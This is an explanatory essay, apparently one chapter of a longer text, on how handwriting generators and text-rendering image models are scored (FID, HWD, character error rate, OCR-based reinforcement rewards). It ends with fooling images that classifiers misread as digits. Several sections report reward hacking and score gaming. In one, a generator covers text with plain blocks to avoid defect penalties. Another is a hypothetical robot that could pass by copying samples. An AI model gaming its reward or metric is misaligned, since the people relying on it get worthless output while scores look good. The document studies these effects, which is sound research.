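*P*(*D*) describes a limit, but not how near a given system is to it. Blau and Michaeli plotted 16 programs for enlarging photographs and found that distortion and perceptual quality can improve together when a program is far from the limit. Close to the limit, improving one worsens the other. The tradeoff also tends to be milder for distances that capture the content of an image. So a pixel score could be a decent guide through Turry's first clumsy weeks and become a bad one later, which would be an extremal Goodhart effect backed by a proof. *An Introduction to Neural Data Compression* (2022) treats the theorem as a strong argument against waiting for better distances to remove the artefacts. According to *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026), the rise of generative models has encouraged researchers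 to define perceptual quality by comparing whole distributions of images.

### Comparing batches of images

The most widely used score of that kind is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). A network called Inception-v3, which learned from photographs, converts every image into a list of features. FID then compares the means μ and covariances Σ of the features in the real batch (*R*) and the generated one (*G*):

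$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu_R-\mu_G\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_R+\Sigma_G-2(\Sigma_R\Sigma_G)^{1/2}\right)$$

With only one feature, this reduces to (μ<sub>R</sub> − μ<sub>G</sub>)² + (σ<sub>R</sub> − σ<sub>G</sub>)², so the generated images need the right mean and spread. FID largely solves the smear problem because it doesn't pair each generated image with a real one. A crisp stroke that lands one pixel to the left no longer hurts the score, provided that strokes land there about as often as they do in the real images.

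But it creates another loophole. Blau and Michaeli observe that a program could achieve perfect perceptual quality by ignoring its input and returning unrelated real images. Turry could do the same by ignoring every order and posting copies of the sample notes. Nikolaidou and colleagues criticise FID because a generator that has memorised its training data can get an excellent score, since the copies have the same statistics as the originals.

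A cruder problem is that FID is usually computed on only the start of each handwritten line. Inception-v3 expects roughly square images, and a line of writing is long and thin, so researchers shrink each image to a height of 32 pixels and keep only the first 32 pixels of its width. For "Thank you for your order", that is perhaps the first two letters. A model could therefore score well even if it wrote only those letters properly and scribbled the rest.

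Pippi, Quattrini and colleagues (2023), in *HWD*, designed the Handwriting Distance to avoid these faults. They rendered 10,400 English words in 10,400 calligraphic fonts, varied the paper and the colours, and trained a network to name the font in each image. To do this the network had to learn letter shapes and disregard the background. It processes the whole line and produces a series of feature vectors, with more of them for a longer line. For a writer *m*, the score is the distance between two averages:

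$$\mathrm{HWD}_m=\lVert Y_m-Y'_m\rVert_2$$

*Y<sub>m</sub>* is the average of the feature vectors from the writer's real images, and *Y′<sub>m</sub>* is the average from the generated ones. The overall HWD is the mean over writers, and lower is better.

Pippi and colleagues tested both scores on real handwriting. They split each writer's samples in two, used one half as the reference, and treated the other as if a perfect generator had produced it. Then they scored pairs of halves from the same writer and from different writers. A good score should be low for same-writer pairs and high for different-writer pairs, with little overlap. They measured the overlap by the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the cut-off where the rate of wrongly accepting a different writer equals the rate of wrongly rejecting the same writer.

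On IAM, a standard collection of English handwriting by 657 people, the equal error rate was 13.6% for FID and 0.3% for HWD. On RIMES, which has French handwriting by 1,500 people, it was 20.8% for FID and 3.3% for HWD. HWD's highest rate was 5.9%, on Arabic, where FID's was 21.6%. HWD also needs far fewer samples. FID kept falling as the researchers added images, up to at least 2,000, whereas HWD settled after around 100 images. This difference matters a good deal for anyone trying to copy an individual's handwriting, because IAM has only about 20 lines per writer.

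Evidence in the same paper suggests that training on photographs, which critics usually blame for FID's flaws, is only part of the problem. When Pippi and colleagues kept FID's distance formula and cropping but replaced Inception-v3 with VGG16, an older network also trained on photographs, the error rate on IAM fell from 13.6% to 1.6%. Training on fonts, using the whole line and switching to the new distance together reduced it to 0.3%.

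The experiment shows that HWD is very good at telling one person's handwriting from another's. But every sample came from a competent human writer who spelled real words and whose handwriting varied naturally, so the experiment is much weaker evidence about how well HWD works on strange machine output.

HWD compares only averages, so it does not measure how much handwriting varies. This follows from the formula and is not a result that Pippi and colleagues report. Suppose that slant were the only feature, and that a writer's letters lean by 6, 10 and 14 degrees. A machine that leans every letter by exactly 10 degrees would have an HWD of zero. So would a machine that alternates between 30 degrees in the writer's direction and 10 degrees in the opposite direction, even though none of its letters looks like the writer's. Similarly, if a single note happened to have the writer's average features,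 Turry could repeat it forever and get a perfect score. Real HWD uses 512 features, and one note would be unlikely to match them all exactly, but a near match would still score well. FID would penalise both machines in the slant example, because their slants don't have the same spread as the writer's.

HWD is also deliberately insensitive to which words are written. Pippi and colleagues consider it desirable that two different texts in the same hand can be at zero distance, since otherwise nobody could compare new sentences with old samples. As a result, a misspelling in the right handwriting increases the distance very little.

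### Reading the text back

To check the words, engineers use a recogniser's character error rate, which *HTR-ConvText* (2025) writes as

$$\mathrm{CER}=\frac{S+I+D}{N}$$

*S*, *I* and *D* are the numbers of substitutions, insertions and deletions, which add up to the edit distance, and *N* is the length of the intended text. If a note should say "Thank you for your order" and the recogniser outputs "Thank you for your older", there is one error in 24 characters, including spaces, or about 4.2%.

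A generator can score well on this measure by producing text as regular as print, even if it imitates handwriting poorly. Nikolaidou and colleagues give an example with the word "sabotage". A recogniser misread both the real writer's version and an imitation by a generator called WordStylist, because both were in a complicated hand. It correctly read the version by another generator, VATr, which had fewer joins between the letters. VATr's version therefore scored better than the real handwriting, although it was a less faithful copy than WordStylist's.

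The error rate can therefore be low because the generator has simplified the style, or high because the recogniser is poor. *Diffusion-Based Ukrainian Handwritten Text Generation with Cross-Domain Style Transfer* treats its error rate as an upper bound on the generator's mistakes, because the recogniser also makes a fair number of errors on real Ukrainian cursive.

Some researchers now report the absolute difference between the recogniser's error rates on generated and real handwriting, which they call ΔCER. This improves on using the error rate for generated handwriting alone, because a machine no longer scores better by writing more legibly than the people it imitates, and some of the recogniser's own weakness cancels out. But ΔCER doesn't account for what causes the errors. If a recogniser misreads 10% of the characters in a doctor's messy handwriting, a machine that imitates it in neat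 print with about 10% of the characters wrong could have a ΔCER near zero.

### Four generators, several rankings

Nikolaidou and colleagues provide the best demonstration that these scores measure different things. They tested four generators on IAM, using FID, HWD and three task-based measures. For the first, they trained a recogniser only on a generator's output and measured its error rate on real handwriting, which is low only if the generated words are legible and varied. For the second, they trained a classifier to identify real writers and counted how often it attributed a generated word to the writer whose style the generator was copying. For the third, they measured how many errors a recogniser trained on real handwriting made on generated words that had not been in the training data.

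| | FID | HWD | Error of recogniser trained on the output | Writer identified correctly | Error on new words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real images | – | – | 5.14% | 82.05% | – |
| GANwriting | 37.41 | 0.610 | 39.56% | 4.59% | 7.45% |
| SmartPatch | 48.24 | 0.641 | 39.22% | 3.00% | 9.20% |
| VATr | 27.79 | 0.591 | 21.37% | 1.39% | 5.42% |
| WordStylist | 36.69 | 0.303 | 8.23% | 67.12% | 29.85% |

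GANwriting and WordStylist have almost the same FID, but the classifier recognised the intended writer in 67% of WordStylist's words and in fewer than 5% of GANwriting's. VATr has the best FID and the most legible new words, but it is the worst of the four at reproducing a recognisable hand. Its FID and HWD are not strictly comparable with the others, since the researchers followed VATr's original procedure and compared its output with processed versions of the real images. HWD is better than FID at identifying WordStylist as the best imitator, but it does not show that a recogniser misreads nearly a third of the characters in WordStylist's new words.

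Nikolaidou and colleagues then tested whether the generated words were useful for training a recogniser. They generated 180,000 words with GANwriting and 180,000 with WordStylist, and added each set to the real training data. Both sets made the recogniser worse. They tried again with only the words that an existing recogniser could read perfectly, which left about 130,000 from GANwriting and 44,000 from WordStylist. The WordStylist words now helped, reducing the error rate on real handwriting to 4.49%. The GANwriting words still did not, although there were three times as many and all of them were legible. They lacked variety, which a legibility score does not measure.

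Task-based measures are proxies too. The style classifier identifies only 82% of real samples correctly, so it is an unreliable measure of style, and Robotica does not sell training sets for recognisers. But readers can compare the scores across a row to see where a generator is weak.

### Scores in current use

Researchers still use FID despite the criticism, and in 2025 and 2026 they mostly report it next to HWD and some version of the character error rate. For example, *Autoregressive Styled Text Image Generation, but Make it Reliable* (2025) uses HWD, ΔCER, FID and a variant called BFID. Some researchers add Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which uses the same network as FID but doesn't assume that features follow a bell curve. In their 2024 critique, Nikolaidou and colleagues consider KID inadequate for handwriting too, because it was also designed for natural images. Researchers report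 LPIPS and SSIM less regularly. The Ukrainian project uses LPIPS as a secondary check.

Reporting several scores makes it easier to see when one improves while another gets worse. In *ScriptViT*, Acharya and Baskota (2025) report that their generator has the best FID, KID and HWD of the eight compared, but the second-worst ΔCER, at 0.27. VATr has a ΔCER of 0.00 in the same comparison but a clearly worse HWD. Acharya and Baskota took the other generators' scores from an earlier paper, so small differences mean little, but the gap in ΔCER is not small.

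Sesay, Yu and Karlsson (2026), in *HandwritingAgent*, found a similar split with a different method. Their system uses a general-purpose language model, GPT 5.6 Sol, to plan each letter and write it as a series of pen strokes, without any training on the style it is copying. On single words from IAM, it had the best SSIM, FID and HWD of seven systems but came fifth on character errors. VATr++ had the fewest character errors but the worst HWD. On whole lines of text, HandwritingAgent led on all four scores, so the scores do not always conflict. To save money, the researchers used 250 samples per test. Small samples distort FID, so their FID values are useful only for ranking systems within the same test.

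Images from the same generator can also get similar scores but differ widely in readability. In *Dual Orthogonal Guidance for Robust Diffusion-based Handwritten Text Generation*, Nikolaidou, Retsinas and colleagues (2025) varied one generator's guidance, which is how strongly it steers each image towards the requested text and style. Two settings both had an FID of 22.16, but a recogniser got 22.3% of the characters wrong at one and 7.8% at the other. HWD, where lower is better, was 1.61 for the less readable setting and 1.65 for the other. The figure 22.16 appears three times in their results, so the exact tie may be a copying error, but another pair of settings, with FIDs of 21.48 and 20.66, had error rates of 16.4% and 7.5%.

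The same experiments are consistent with the deduction about averages. With two older kinds of guidance, the generator often drew nearly identical images of a word, even from different random starting points. Yet those two methods had the lowest, and therefore best, HWD in the comparison, at 1.55, while the new method, whose images varied more, scored 1.64 or 1.65. We would expect this if the formula does not depend on variation. But the researchers also suspect that their method lets the style drift a little, which should raise HWD, so the scores are not proof.

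Changing the network behind a score changes what the score measures. *DohaScript* calculates a Fréchet distance for Hindi handwriting with features from a text recogniser, which seems better suited to the job than a photograph classifier. However, the recogniser was trained on Latin script, and the researchers warn that their results inherit its bias. They used it because no public network for handwriting in the Hindi script was available.

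These scores are also used to choose between outputs. *Quo Vadis Handwritten Text Generation for Handwritten Text Recognition?* (Pippi, Nikolaidou and colleagues, 2025) uses HWD and a recogniser's error rate to select which generated lines to keep as training data. When a score is used for selection, what it misses affects which outputs are kept as well as how their quality is reported.

*From Generation to Matching* (Liu, 2026) describes attempts to produce Chinese characters in one person's handwriting from about 200 samples. Some results had a convincing slant and stroke weight but lacked a stroke that the character needs, and Liu warns that a style score can reward a missing stroke. Tighter control of the structure brought the stroke back but made the writing look like a standard font. An automatic check on structure helped catch bad output, but it also rejected 981 of 985 pairs of genuine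 human characters, with 2 passes and 2 undecided results.

Liu eventually gave up on generating characters and assembled rows from real characters by many writers, using a formula to choose them. Of 661 complete rows, the two that the person liked best ranked about 55th and 56th by the formula. This was one person's opinion, without a blind test. Both rows were in the top tenth, so the formula was a reasonable way to discard bad candidates, but choosing the top-ranked row would have missed both favourites.

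## What happens when an image generator is trained to satisfy a text reader?

The closest real counterpart to Turry is an image generator trained to write. If a user asks for a shop window with "New Arrivals" painted on the glass, the generator may misspell the words or draw shapes that belong to no alphabet. Several research groups have tried to fix this with a loop much like Robotica's. The generator makes an image, a text recogniser reads it, and training shifts the generator towards images that score highly.

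This case does not exactly match the handwriting-similarity score. Most of the images are posters, signs and menus, with handwriting as one style among many. The reward depends on the requested words and uses no sample images, so it encourages correct spelling and legibility but not style. The target is broader, since a customer also wants well-formed letters and a picture that still looks good.

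### One round of training

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TextPecker*, give the usual reward as

$$S = 1-\frac{N_e}{N_t}$$

where *N<sub>e</sub>* is the edit distance between the requested text and the recogniser's reading, and *N<sub>t</sub>* is the length of the requested text. This is 1 minus the character error rate.

Most of these groups train with Flow-GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares images made for the same request. Each image gets an *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

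$$A_i=\frac{S_i-\bar{S}}{s_S}$$

A positive advantage makes the generator more likely to repeat the steps that led to the image, and a negative one makes it less likely. Training usually also includes a KL penalty. In *Blame Errant Words, Not the Canvas*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one generator for 320 steps with 16 images per request and another for 360 steps with 24.

Here is an invented group of four images for "Thank you for your order", which has 24 characters.

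| What the image shows | Recogniser's reading | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every letter well formed | Thank you for your order | 1.00 | +0.70 |
| A "d" with a broken stem | Thank you for your order | 1.00 | +0.70 |
| One wrong letter | Thank you for your older | 0.96 | +0.30 |
| The last word missing | Thank you for your | 0.75 | −1.71 |

Training reinforces the image with the broken "d" just as strongly as the perfect note. It also slightly reinforces the misspelled note, because that image scores above the group's average. If the text reader reads every image in a later group correctly, all the advantages are zero, and the generator gets no signal to fix the broken stem.

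### Why recognisers pass malformed letters

People build recognisers to cope with stains, blur, odd fonts and half-hidden letters. A recogniser also learns from ordinary text which words are likely, so it can output "order" even when the "d" is damaged. This is useful for scanning old letters but a drawback for judging penmanship. In *TextVerifier*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe recognition and verification as opposite goals, since a recogniser should ignore variations in shape and a verifier should notice them. The recogniser PP-OCRv6 read a clearly wrong Chinese character with over 0.99 confidence.

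Another problem, which Zhu and colleagues describe, is that recognisers often skip text that is too blurred or distorted to read. Skipping a requested word lowers the reward. But generators also add text that nobody requested, such as tiny print at the foot of a menu, and the reward does not fall if the recogniser skips that. Hu and colleagues observe that this unrequested small print is almost always malformed.

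Zhu and colleagues tested whether existing systems could flag malformed characters in generated images. Three specialist OCR systems scored zero on English text because they output plain text and cannot mark a character as malformed. This confirms that a malformed letter can lower the reward only if it changes the text the OCR system outputs, but it does not show how often that happens. General-purpose models, which can be instructed to mark malformed characters, did slightly better. GPT-5 scored 0.17 on a scale where 1 means finding every malformed character without false alarms. A model that the researchers trained for the task scored 0.86.

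Chen and colleagues tested whether low confidence from the recogniser could reveal errors. Annotators checked 7,358 Chinese characters in generated images and found 642 errors. Flagging characters with a PP-OCRv6 confidence below 0.90 caught 223 of them. The best threshold, chosen with hindsight, caught 400 but also flagged 479 correct characters. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, caught only 37, even though the prompt included the character each picture was supposed to show.

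A recogniser can also be too harsh. In *Decompose Radicals, Then Reward* (Xie, Ye and Chen, 2026), a specialist OCR system mistook a malformed Chinese character for a different one, so it scored 0, while a general-purpose model inferred the intended character from its neighbours, so it scored 1. Neither score measures how much of the character was correct. The zero is a particular problem for training because if every image in a group fails on a difficult character, the closest attempt gets no credit for being closer.

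### Large gains for weak generators

A reward with these faults can still work very well. Zhu and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev, an open image generator that is weak at text, with a recogniser's reward and, separately, with their own reward, which also penalises malformed characters. Their structural quality score, roughly the share of characters in the image that are well formed, was 0.672 before training, 0.976 with the recogniser's reward and 0.988 with the new one. The recogniser's reward therefore achieved 96% of the new reward's improvement, even though a recogniser's output cannot show that a letter is malformed.

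The likely reason is that FLUX's faults were severe. A recogniser can read a letter with a broken stem but not a scribble, so the reward trains the generator to turn scribbles into letters. The recogniser is most likely to read standard letter shapes correctly. While the faults are this severe, the proxy and the target rise together, as they did in Turry's first weeks.

TextPecker supplied the new reward and also judged structural quality. That gives an unfair advantage to the version trained on the new reward, so the last 0.012 means little. The version trained with the recogniser never trained on TextPecker's judgements, so its much larger gain is better evidence. A separate measure of whether the right words appeared also rose for this version, from 0.336 to 0.602, so it did not improve its score simply by leaving out difficult words.

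Hu and colleagues got a similar result when they trained the same generator with a recogniser's reward. The generator's word accuracy on CVTG-2K, a set of text-rendering tasks, rose from 0.503 to 0.686. All twelve of their measures improved, including a glyph score that rose from 0.464 to 0.726.

Some of the success depends on closing loopholes in the reward in advance. Sun, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *VAR RL Done Right*, raised another generator's word accuracy from 0.554 to 0.784. A reward that only checked whether each requested word appeared would have let a generator write a word five times and rely on one copy being legible. They therefore score a repeated word by the recogniser's lowest confidence among its copies, and they subtract a penalty when the image has too many or too few characters. Their tests measured text accuracy and how well the image matched the request, but not whether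 the letters were well formed.

### Mixed results for a stronger generator

Qwen-Image-2512 writes well without extra training, with a word accuracy of 0.844 on the same tasks. When Hu and colleagues trained it on English text with the recogniser's reward, six of the twelve measures improved and six got worse. Word accuracy fell to 0.832 and the glyph score from 0.899 to 0.876. On a different set of tasks, the average edit distance improved from 24.5 to 19.6.

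The evidence that this is a Goodhart effect is ambiguous. In the clearest case, the recogniser's score would keep rising while the writing got worse. Here, CVTG-2K's word accuracy fell along with the glyph score, and word accuracy is very close to the proxy because it also comes from a text reader. Omissions could also have lowered the glyph score, which counts a missing phrase as zero.

The advantage formula suggests another explanation. If 16 images are all good but the recogniser misreads a single letter in one of them, that image gets a reward of 0.96 and the other 15 get 1. Dividing by the small standard deviation gives the misread image an advantage of −3.9, more than twice the penalty for the missing word in the earlier example. Once most of the text is correct, a growing share of the training signal may therefore come from the recogniser's own mistakes. This is consistent with the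 training curves, in which the version trained with the recogniser's reward levelled off and then declined. Hu and colleagues attribute the decline to the recogniser misreading malformed letters and to a lack of useful signal once the text is nearly right.

Part of the weakness also comes from how training distributes the reward, rather than from the recogniser itself. Flow-GRPO applies one advantage to the whole image, so if a poster has a perfect title and a garbled subtitle, training encourages or discourages both together. Hu and colleagues' method, SCANNER, scores each piece of text separately and applies the result to that part of the image. With the same recogniser, SCANNER raised FLUX's word accuracy from 0.686 to 0.809.

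A decline is not inevitable either. When Zhu and colleagues trained the original Qwen-Image with a recogniser's reward, its word accuracy on CVTG-2K rose from 0.834 to 0.893. The two experiments differed in generator version, image size and other respects, so it is hard to say what reversed the result.

Hu and colleagues also asked ten people to compare four versions of Qwen-Image-2512. For each request, the participants saw one image from each version, in random order and without labels, and picked the best.

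| Version | Best text accuracy | Best-looking text |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 21.3% | 24.8% |
| Recogniser's reward | 9.4% | 13.1% |
| TextPecker's reward | 22.5% | 22.7% |
| The researchers' own reward, with SCANNER | 46.8% | 39.4% |

The four-way vote recorded only first choices, so these figures don't establish that people preferred the untrained generator to the one trained with a recogniser. On text accuracy, people chose the recogniser-trained image 9.4% of the time and the untrained image 21.3% of the time. In the remaining 69.3% of choices, they picked one of the other two versions, so their preference between the recogniser-trained and untrained images is unknown. In a direct comparison, the recogniser-trained image could therefore have won anywhere between 9.4% and 78.7% of the time.

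The low figure could be due to competition between similar images. All three trained versions learned from the same requests and may often have made the same corrections. If the recogniser-trained image was usually a slightly worse version of the winner, it would get few votes even if it beat the untrained image. But if the other two versions did not affect how people ranked this pair, the untrained generator would win about 69% of direct contests. The vote is a reason to suspect harm, which a two-way comparison would confirm or rule out. Hu and colleagues do not report how many images the participants judged or the recogniser's scores for those images, so we can't conclude from the vote that the proxy and people's preferences moved in opposite directions.

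### Rewards that judge letter shapes

The groups that criticise recognisers have built replacements that look at shapes as well as words. For TextPecker, annotators marked malformed characters in generated images, and a program made further examples by deleting, swapping and inserting strokes in Chinese characters. Half of the reward depends on the words and half on the shapes. The shape half is

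$$S_Q=\mathrm{clip}\!\left(1-5\,\frac{N_a}{N_P},\,0,\,1\right)$$

where *N<sub>a</sub>* is the number of malformed characters, *N<sub>P</sub>* is the total number of characters in the image, and "clip" keeps the result between 0 and 1. The factor of 5 makes rare errors expensive, so one bad character in twenty costs a quarter of this half. TextDART, the reward that Hu and colleagues use with SCANNER, combines words and shapes in a similar way but also locates each piece of text.

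TextVerifier is the closest of these rewards to Robotica's camera because it is a similarity score. For each Chinese character, Chen and colleagues took 500 normal images and grouped them into ten typical forms. The verifier measures the distance *s* from a new character to the nearest form, and the reward is

$$r=\mathrm{clip}\!\left(2-\frac{s}{\delta},\,0,\,1\right)$$

where δ is a threshold that about 90% of normal characters meet. Every character within the threshold gets full marks, so the generator gains nothing by copying a typical form ever more exactly. Beyond it, the reward falls steadily and reaches zero at twice the threshold. The full reward for an image gives this shape score a weight of 0.8 and the recogniser's reading a weight of 0.2.

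Chen and colleagues then removed the shape score to test the recogniser's reward alone. They trained the original Qwen-Image on Chinese text and measured the share of requested characters it drew correctly. This share was 0.812 before training, 0.822 with only the recogniser's reward and 0.915 with the full reward. The next table lists this result with the others. The scales differ, so only comparisons along a row are meaningful.

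| Experiment | Judge | Before training | Recogniser's reward | Reward that includes shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX, English (Zhu and colleagues) | TextPecker | 0.672 | 0.976 | 0.988 |
| FLUX, English (Hu and colleagues) | TextDART | 0.464 | 0.726 | 0.905 |
| Qwen-Image, Chinese (Zhu and colleagues) | TextPecker | 0.933 | 0.953 | 0.973 |
| Qwen-Image, Chinese (Chen and colleagues) | TextVerifier | 0.812 | 0.822 | 0.915 |
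| Qwen-Image-2512, Chinese (Hu and colleagues) | TextDART | 0.945 | 0.935 | 0.970 |
| Qwen-Image-2512, English (Hu and colleagues) | TextDART | 0.899 | 0.876 | 0.970 |

The recogniser's reward accounts for most of the available gain with FLUX, half or a tenth of it with Qwen-Image, and none with Qwen-Image-2512. This pattern fits the idea that a recogniser is a good guide until the only faults left are ones it misses. Language probably matters too. Chen and colleagues argue that a wrong shape in English usually changes the word the recogniser reads, whereas it usually accepts a Chinese character with a missing stroke. But language cannot be the whole explanation, because the reward accounts for none of the gain with Qwen-Image-2512 even in English.

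In every row, the judge is also the model that supplied the reward in the last column. A generator might have learned to score well with that judge without improving its letters, and the best check is to have a different judge score it. When TextVerifier was the judge, a generator trained on TextPecker's reward scored 0.919, slightly higher than the 0.915 scored by the one trained on TextVerifier's reward.

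Xie and colleagues provide a second check of this kind. Their reward breaks each Chinese character into its components and their arrangement, and gives partial credit for the parts that match. The malformed character that earned 0 from one reader and 1 from another gets 0.22. On one set of tasks, TextPecker gave 0.979 to the generator trained on components and 0.973 to the one trained on TextPecker's own reward. Xie and colleagues took the second figure from published results rather than repeating the training. In both checks, the generator that had never trained on the judge did slightly better, which would be surprising if the gains came mostly from tricks that work on one judge. The judges could still miss the same errors. For example, TextDART is not fully independent of TextPecker, because its annotators started from labels proposed by TextPecker.

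Different measures of text accuracy can rank the same models differently. Zhu and colleagues used CVTG-2K to compare two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5, one trained on TextPecker's reward and the other on a text recogniser's. The TextPecker version scored 8.3 points higher on the benchmark's word accuracy but 7.8 points lower on TextPecker's own measure of whether the words were right. They take this as a sign that text readers overrate malformed writing. But TextPecker gave the two versions almost identical scores for structure, 0.944 and 0.943, so malformed letters probably don't explain the disagreement.

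In *TextAlign*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a general-purpose model to supply the reward by checking each image for eight kinds of defect, then measured the results with a separate text reader. The share of images with exactly the right words rose from 16.7% to 20.4% for FLUX and from 52.8% to 56.5% for a stronger generator, Z-Image-Turbo. These gains are modest, but they are hard to attribute to the generators merely exploiting the reward model. People also preferred the trained versions, both for the accuracy of the text and for how well it fitted the scene. The text reader could not confirm that the letters themselves were better drawn.

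### Hiding the text

A reward that penalizes malformed letters can train a generator to draw better letters, but sometimes the generator learns to hide the text instead. Hu and colleagues found this while adjusting the KL penalty, which they applied separately to text areas and the background. When they weighted both areas equally, the generator learned to cover text with plain blocks to avoid the penalty for defects. This is reward hacking, because a plain block contains no malformed letters but is useless to someone who asked for text.

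Their formulas show how hiding text can pay. Suppose a request is for "NEW BOOKS", and the generator can draw "NEW" but makes a mess of "BOOKS". The part of the reward that covers the whole image is an average of two scores, one for words and one for shapes. One word of two is right, so the word score is 0.5. The shape score counts an unreadable word as three defects, and it divides the defects by the sum of the readable characters and the defects, which gives

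$$1-\frac{3}{3+3}=0.5$$

The average is 0.5. If a plain block covers "BOOKS", the word score stays at 0.5, but the shape score rises to 1 because no defects are visible, and the average rises to 0.75. The part of the reward that scores separate pieces of text does not prevent this, since it gives zero for both a missing word and an unreadable one. Drawing "BOOKS" properly would earn 1, so covering the word raises the reward only while the generator cannot write it.

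In the researchers' sample images, doubling the weight on the background stopped the trick, and the generator drew the requested text correctly. They did not count how often the blocks appeared under each setting. Among the other settings, a uniform penalty over the whole image left some misspellings, and removing the penalty from the text areas led the generator to add extra letters.

The eight checks in *TextAlign* have a similar weakness in principle. The reward is the share of checks that find no defect, and each check counts equally however many errors it finds. A sign with no text fails the checks for missing text and missing words, and perhaps the one for missing letters, so it could score at least 5/8. A long notice with one misshapen letter, one extra word, one dropped letter and one wrong letter fails four checks and scores 4/8, although it is still readable. Cui and colleagues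 do not report that any generator exploited this, and a KL penalty discourages leaving text out entirely.

The reward used by Xie and colleagues has a different weakness, because its word half gives the maximum score whenever the requested text appears anywhere in the recogniser's output, even with other text around it. Their component score does penalise surplus text, so the two halves partly compensate for each other's weaknesses.

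A reward that judges shapes can also mark correct writing as wrong. On Chen and colleagues' 7,358 annotated characters, TextPecker caught 491 of the 642 errors but also flagged 531 correct characters. According to Zhu and colleagues, it fails mainly on extremely stylised lettering, where artistic distortion is hard to tell from a mistake. A generator trained on such a reward scores lower for unusual but legitimate letters, and it can avoid this by drawing plainer ones.

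The results show some loss of variety, although no experiment traces it to false alarms. On a measure of how much a generator's images differ from one another, Qwen-Image scored 0.202 before training, 0.175 after training on TextVerifier's reward and 0.165 after training on TextPecker's. A score for general appeal also fell, from 0.665 to 0.633 and 0.629 respectively. Zhu and colleagues say that training on text rewards alone inevitably makes the pictures less attractive, and they add two scores for appearance in some experiments to counter this.

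Variety is part of the skill of handwriting. After training by Cui and colleagues, Z-Image-Turbo wrote exactly the right words in 69% of the images that called for handwriting, compared with 56% across all ten image categories. Handwriting was one of its best categories, but a text reader produced both figures, and neither measures how much the letters vary.

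## Can a system score well on handwritten characters without the skill?

A system can earn a high score on handwritten characters without being able to write. The scoring program may give a high score to an odd output that doesn't deserve it, or the score may be accurate but measure only part of the skill, as a spelling test does.

Suppose handwriting has several parts, *G*₁, *G*₂ and so on, and engineers use a score *M* to measure *G*₁. An output *games* the score if *M* is high while *G*₁ is low. The score has *partial coverage* if a high *M* reliably means a high *G*₁ but the other parts go unmeasured. The text readers in the previous section had both faults. They passed some malformed letters, and even their correct readings contained no information about variety. A gamed score needs a better scoring program or tighter limits on what the system can produce, while a score with partial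 coverage needs more tests alongside it.

### Static that passes for digits

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune give the classic example of a gamed score in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014). They searched for the images that LeNet, a network that reads handwritten digits, would classify most confidently. LeNet had learned from MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of the digits 0 to 9, and misread only 0.94% of ordinary test digits.

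The search imitated evolution. It began with 28-by-28-pixel images of random noise and kept the best image so far for each digit. At each step, the program picked an image, changed some of its pixels at random and ran the result through LeNet. If LeNet's confidence that the new image was a 3 was higher than for any earlier image, the new image replaced the best one for 3. The search had no other test of whether an image looked like a digit.

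In fewer than 50 generations, every run produced images that LeNet classified as each of the ten digits with at least 99.99% confidence. To a person, they looked like television static. Nguyen and colleagues then generated images with a formula that turns each pixel's position into a shade of grey, which often produces lines and symmetrical patterns. LeNet classified these with the same confidence, though they were also unrecognisable. The images for 1 tended to have vertical bars, and those for 2 a horizontal bar in the lower half. The search had apparently found features that distinguish one digit from the others and left out the rest of the digit.

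The researchers had hoped for recognisable images. Their second method can make them, as visitors to the website PicBreeder had shown by using it to breed pictures that both people and a classifier could name. In the experiment, a classifier chose which images survived, instead of people as on PicBreeder.

It seems strange that an accurate classifier could be so sure about static, but a classifier answers a narrower question than it appears to. It estimates the probability of each label given an image *x*, and its ten probabilities must add up to 1. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a 3 is

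$$p(3\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid 3)\,p(3)}{\sum_{k=0}^{9}p(x\mid k)\,p(k)}$$

Suppose all ten digits are equally common, and a certain patch of static would turn up once in 10³⁰⁰ attempts to write a 3 and once in 10³⁰⁶ attempts to write any other digit. No one will ever write it by accident, but Bayes' rule uses only the ratio of these probabilities, so it gives 3 a probability of 99.999%. Even a faultless classifier would therefore be almost certain that the image is a 3, because its calculation assumes that somebody was writing a digit. Its output leaves out *p*(*x*), the probability of meeting such an image at all.

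Real classifiers such as LeNet learn the boundaries between digits from images of digits, but the region for each digit extends far beyond the training data. Nguyen and colleagues' leading hypothesis is that an image deep inside one of these regions gets high confidence however little it resembles the digit. This is an extremal Goodhart effect, because LeNet's confidence is a good guide for ordinary handwriting but useless for images far from it.

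Nguyen and colleagues tried to fix this by adding an eleventh label, "fooling image", and retraining the digit classifier. They did this 15 times, until fooling images made up a quarter of its training set, but the search still found new images that the network classified as digits with 99.99% confidence. Retraining worked better on a network that classifies photographs, where median confidence in fooling images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that evolved patterns are easier to tell apart from photographs than from digits.

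A second digit network, which differed only in its random starting weights, gave 46% of the fake images the same label as the first network did. Both networks were at least 99% confident in the same label for 27% of the images. Checking with a second network would therefore expose many of the fakes, at least until someone searched for images that fool both.

Newer networks have the same problem. *SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) used a simpler search that starts from a blank image, changes one random pixel value at a time and keeps the change if the network's confidence rises. On MNIST, it reached 99.68% confidence after changing about a fifth of the pixels. Against ViT-B/16, a more modern classifier of photographs, it reached a median confidence of 99.6% after changing fewer than 4% of the pixels.

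Gupta and colleagues also repeated the older experiments and found that the results depended heavily on the amount of searching. In 2014, evolving individual pixels had reached a median confidence of only about 22% on photograph categories, which made the classifier look fairly resistant. The repeat reached 26% with the same settings and 99.9% with about six times as many queries. Gupta and colleagues also found that retraining gave only partial protection, although they adjusted just the last layer of each network, a weaker repair than the one in 2014.

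Another possible defence is to estimate whether an image resembles the training data, which nearly supplies the missing *p*(*x*). According to *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), detectors based on a network's confidence miss fooling images, while one based on its internal features catches all of them. But a search that also optimises against that detector evades it and remains just as successful at fooling the classifier.

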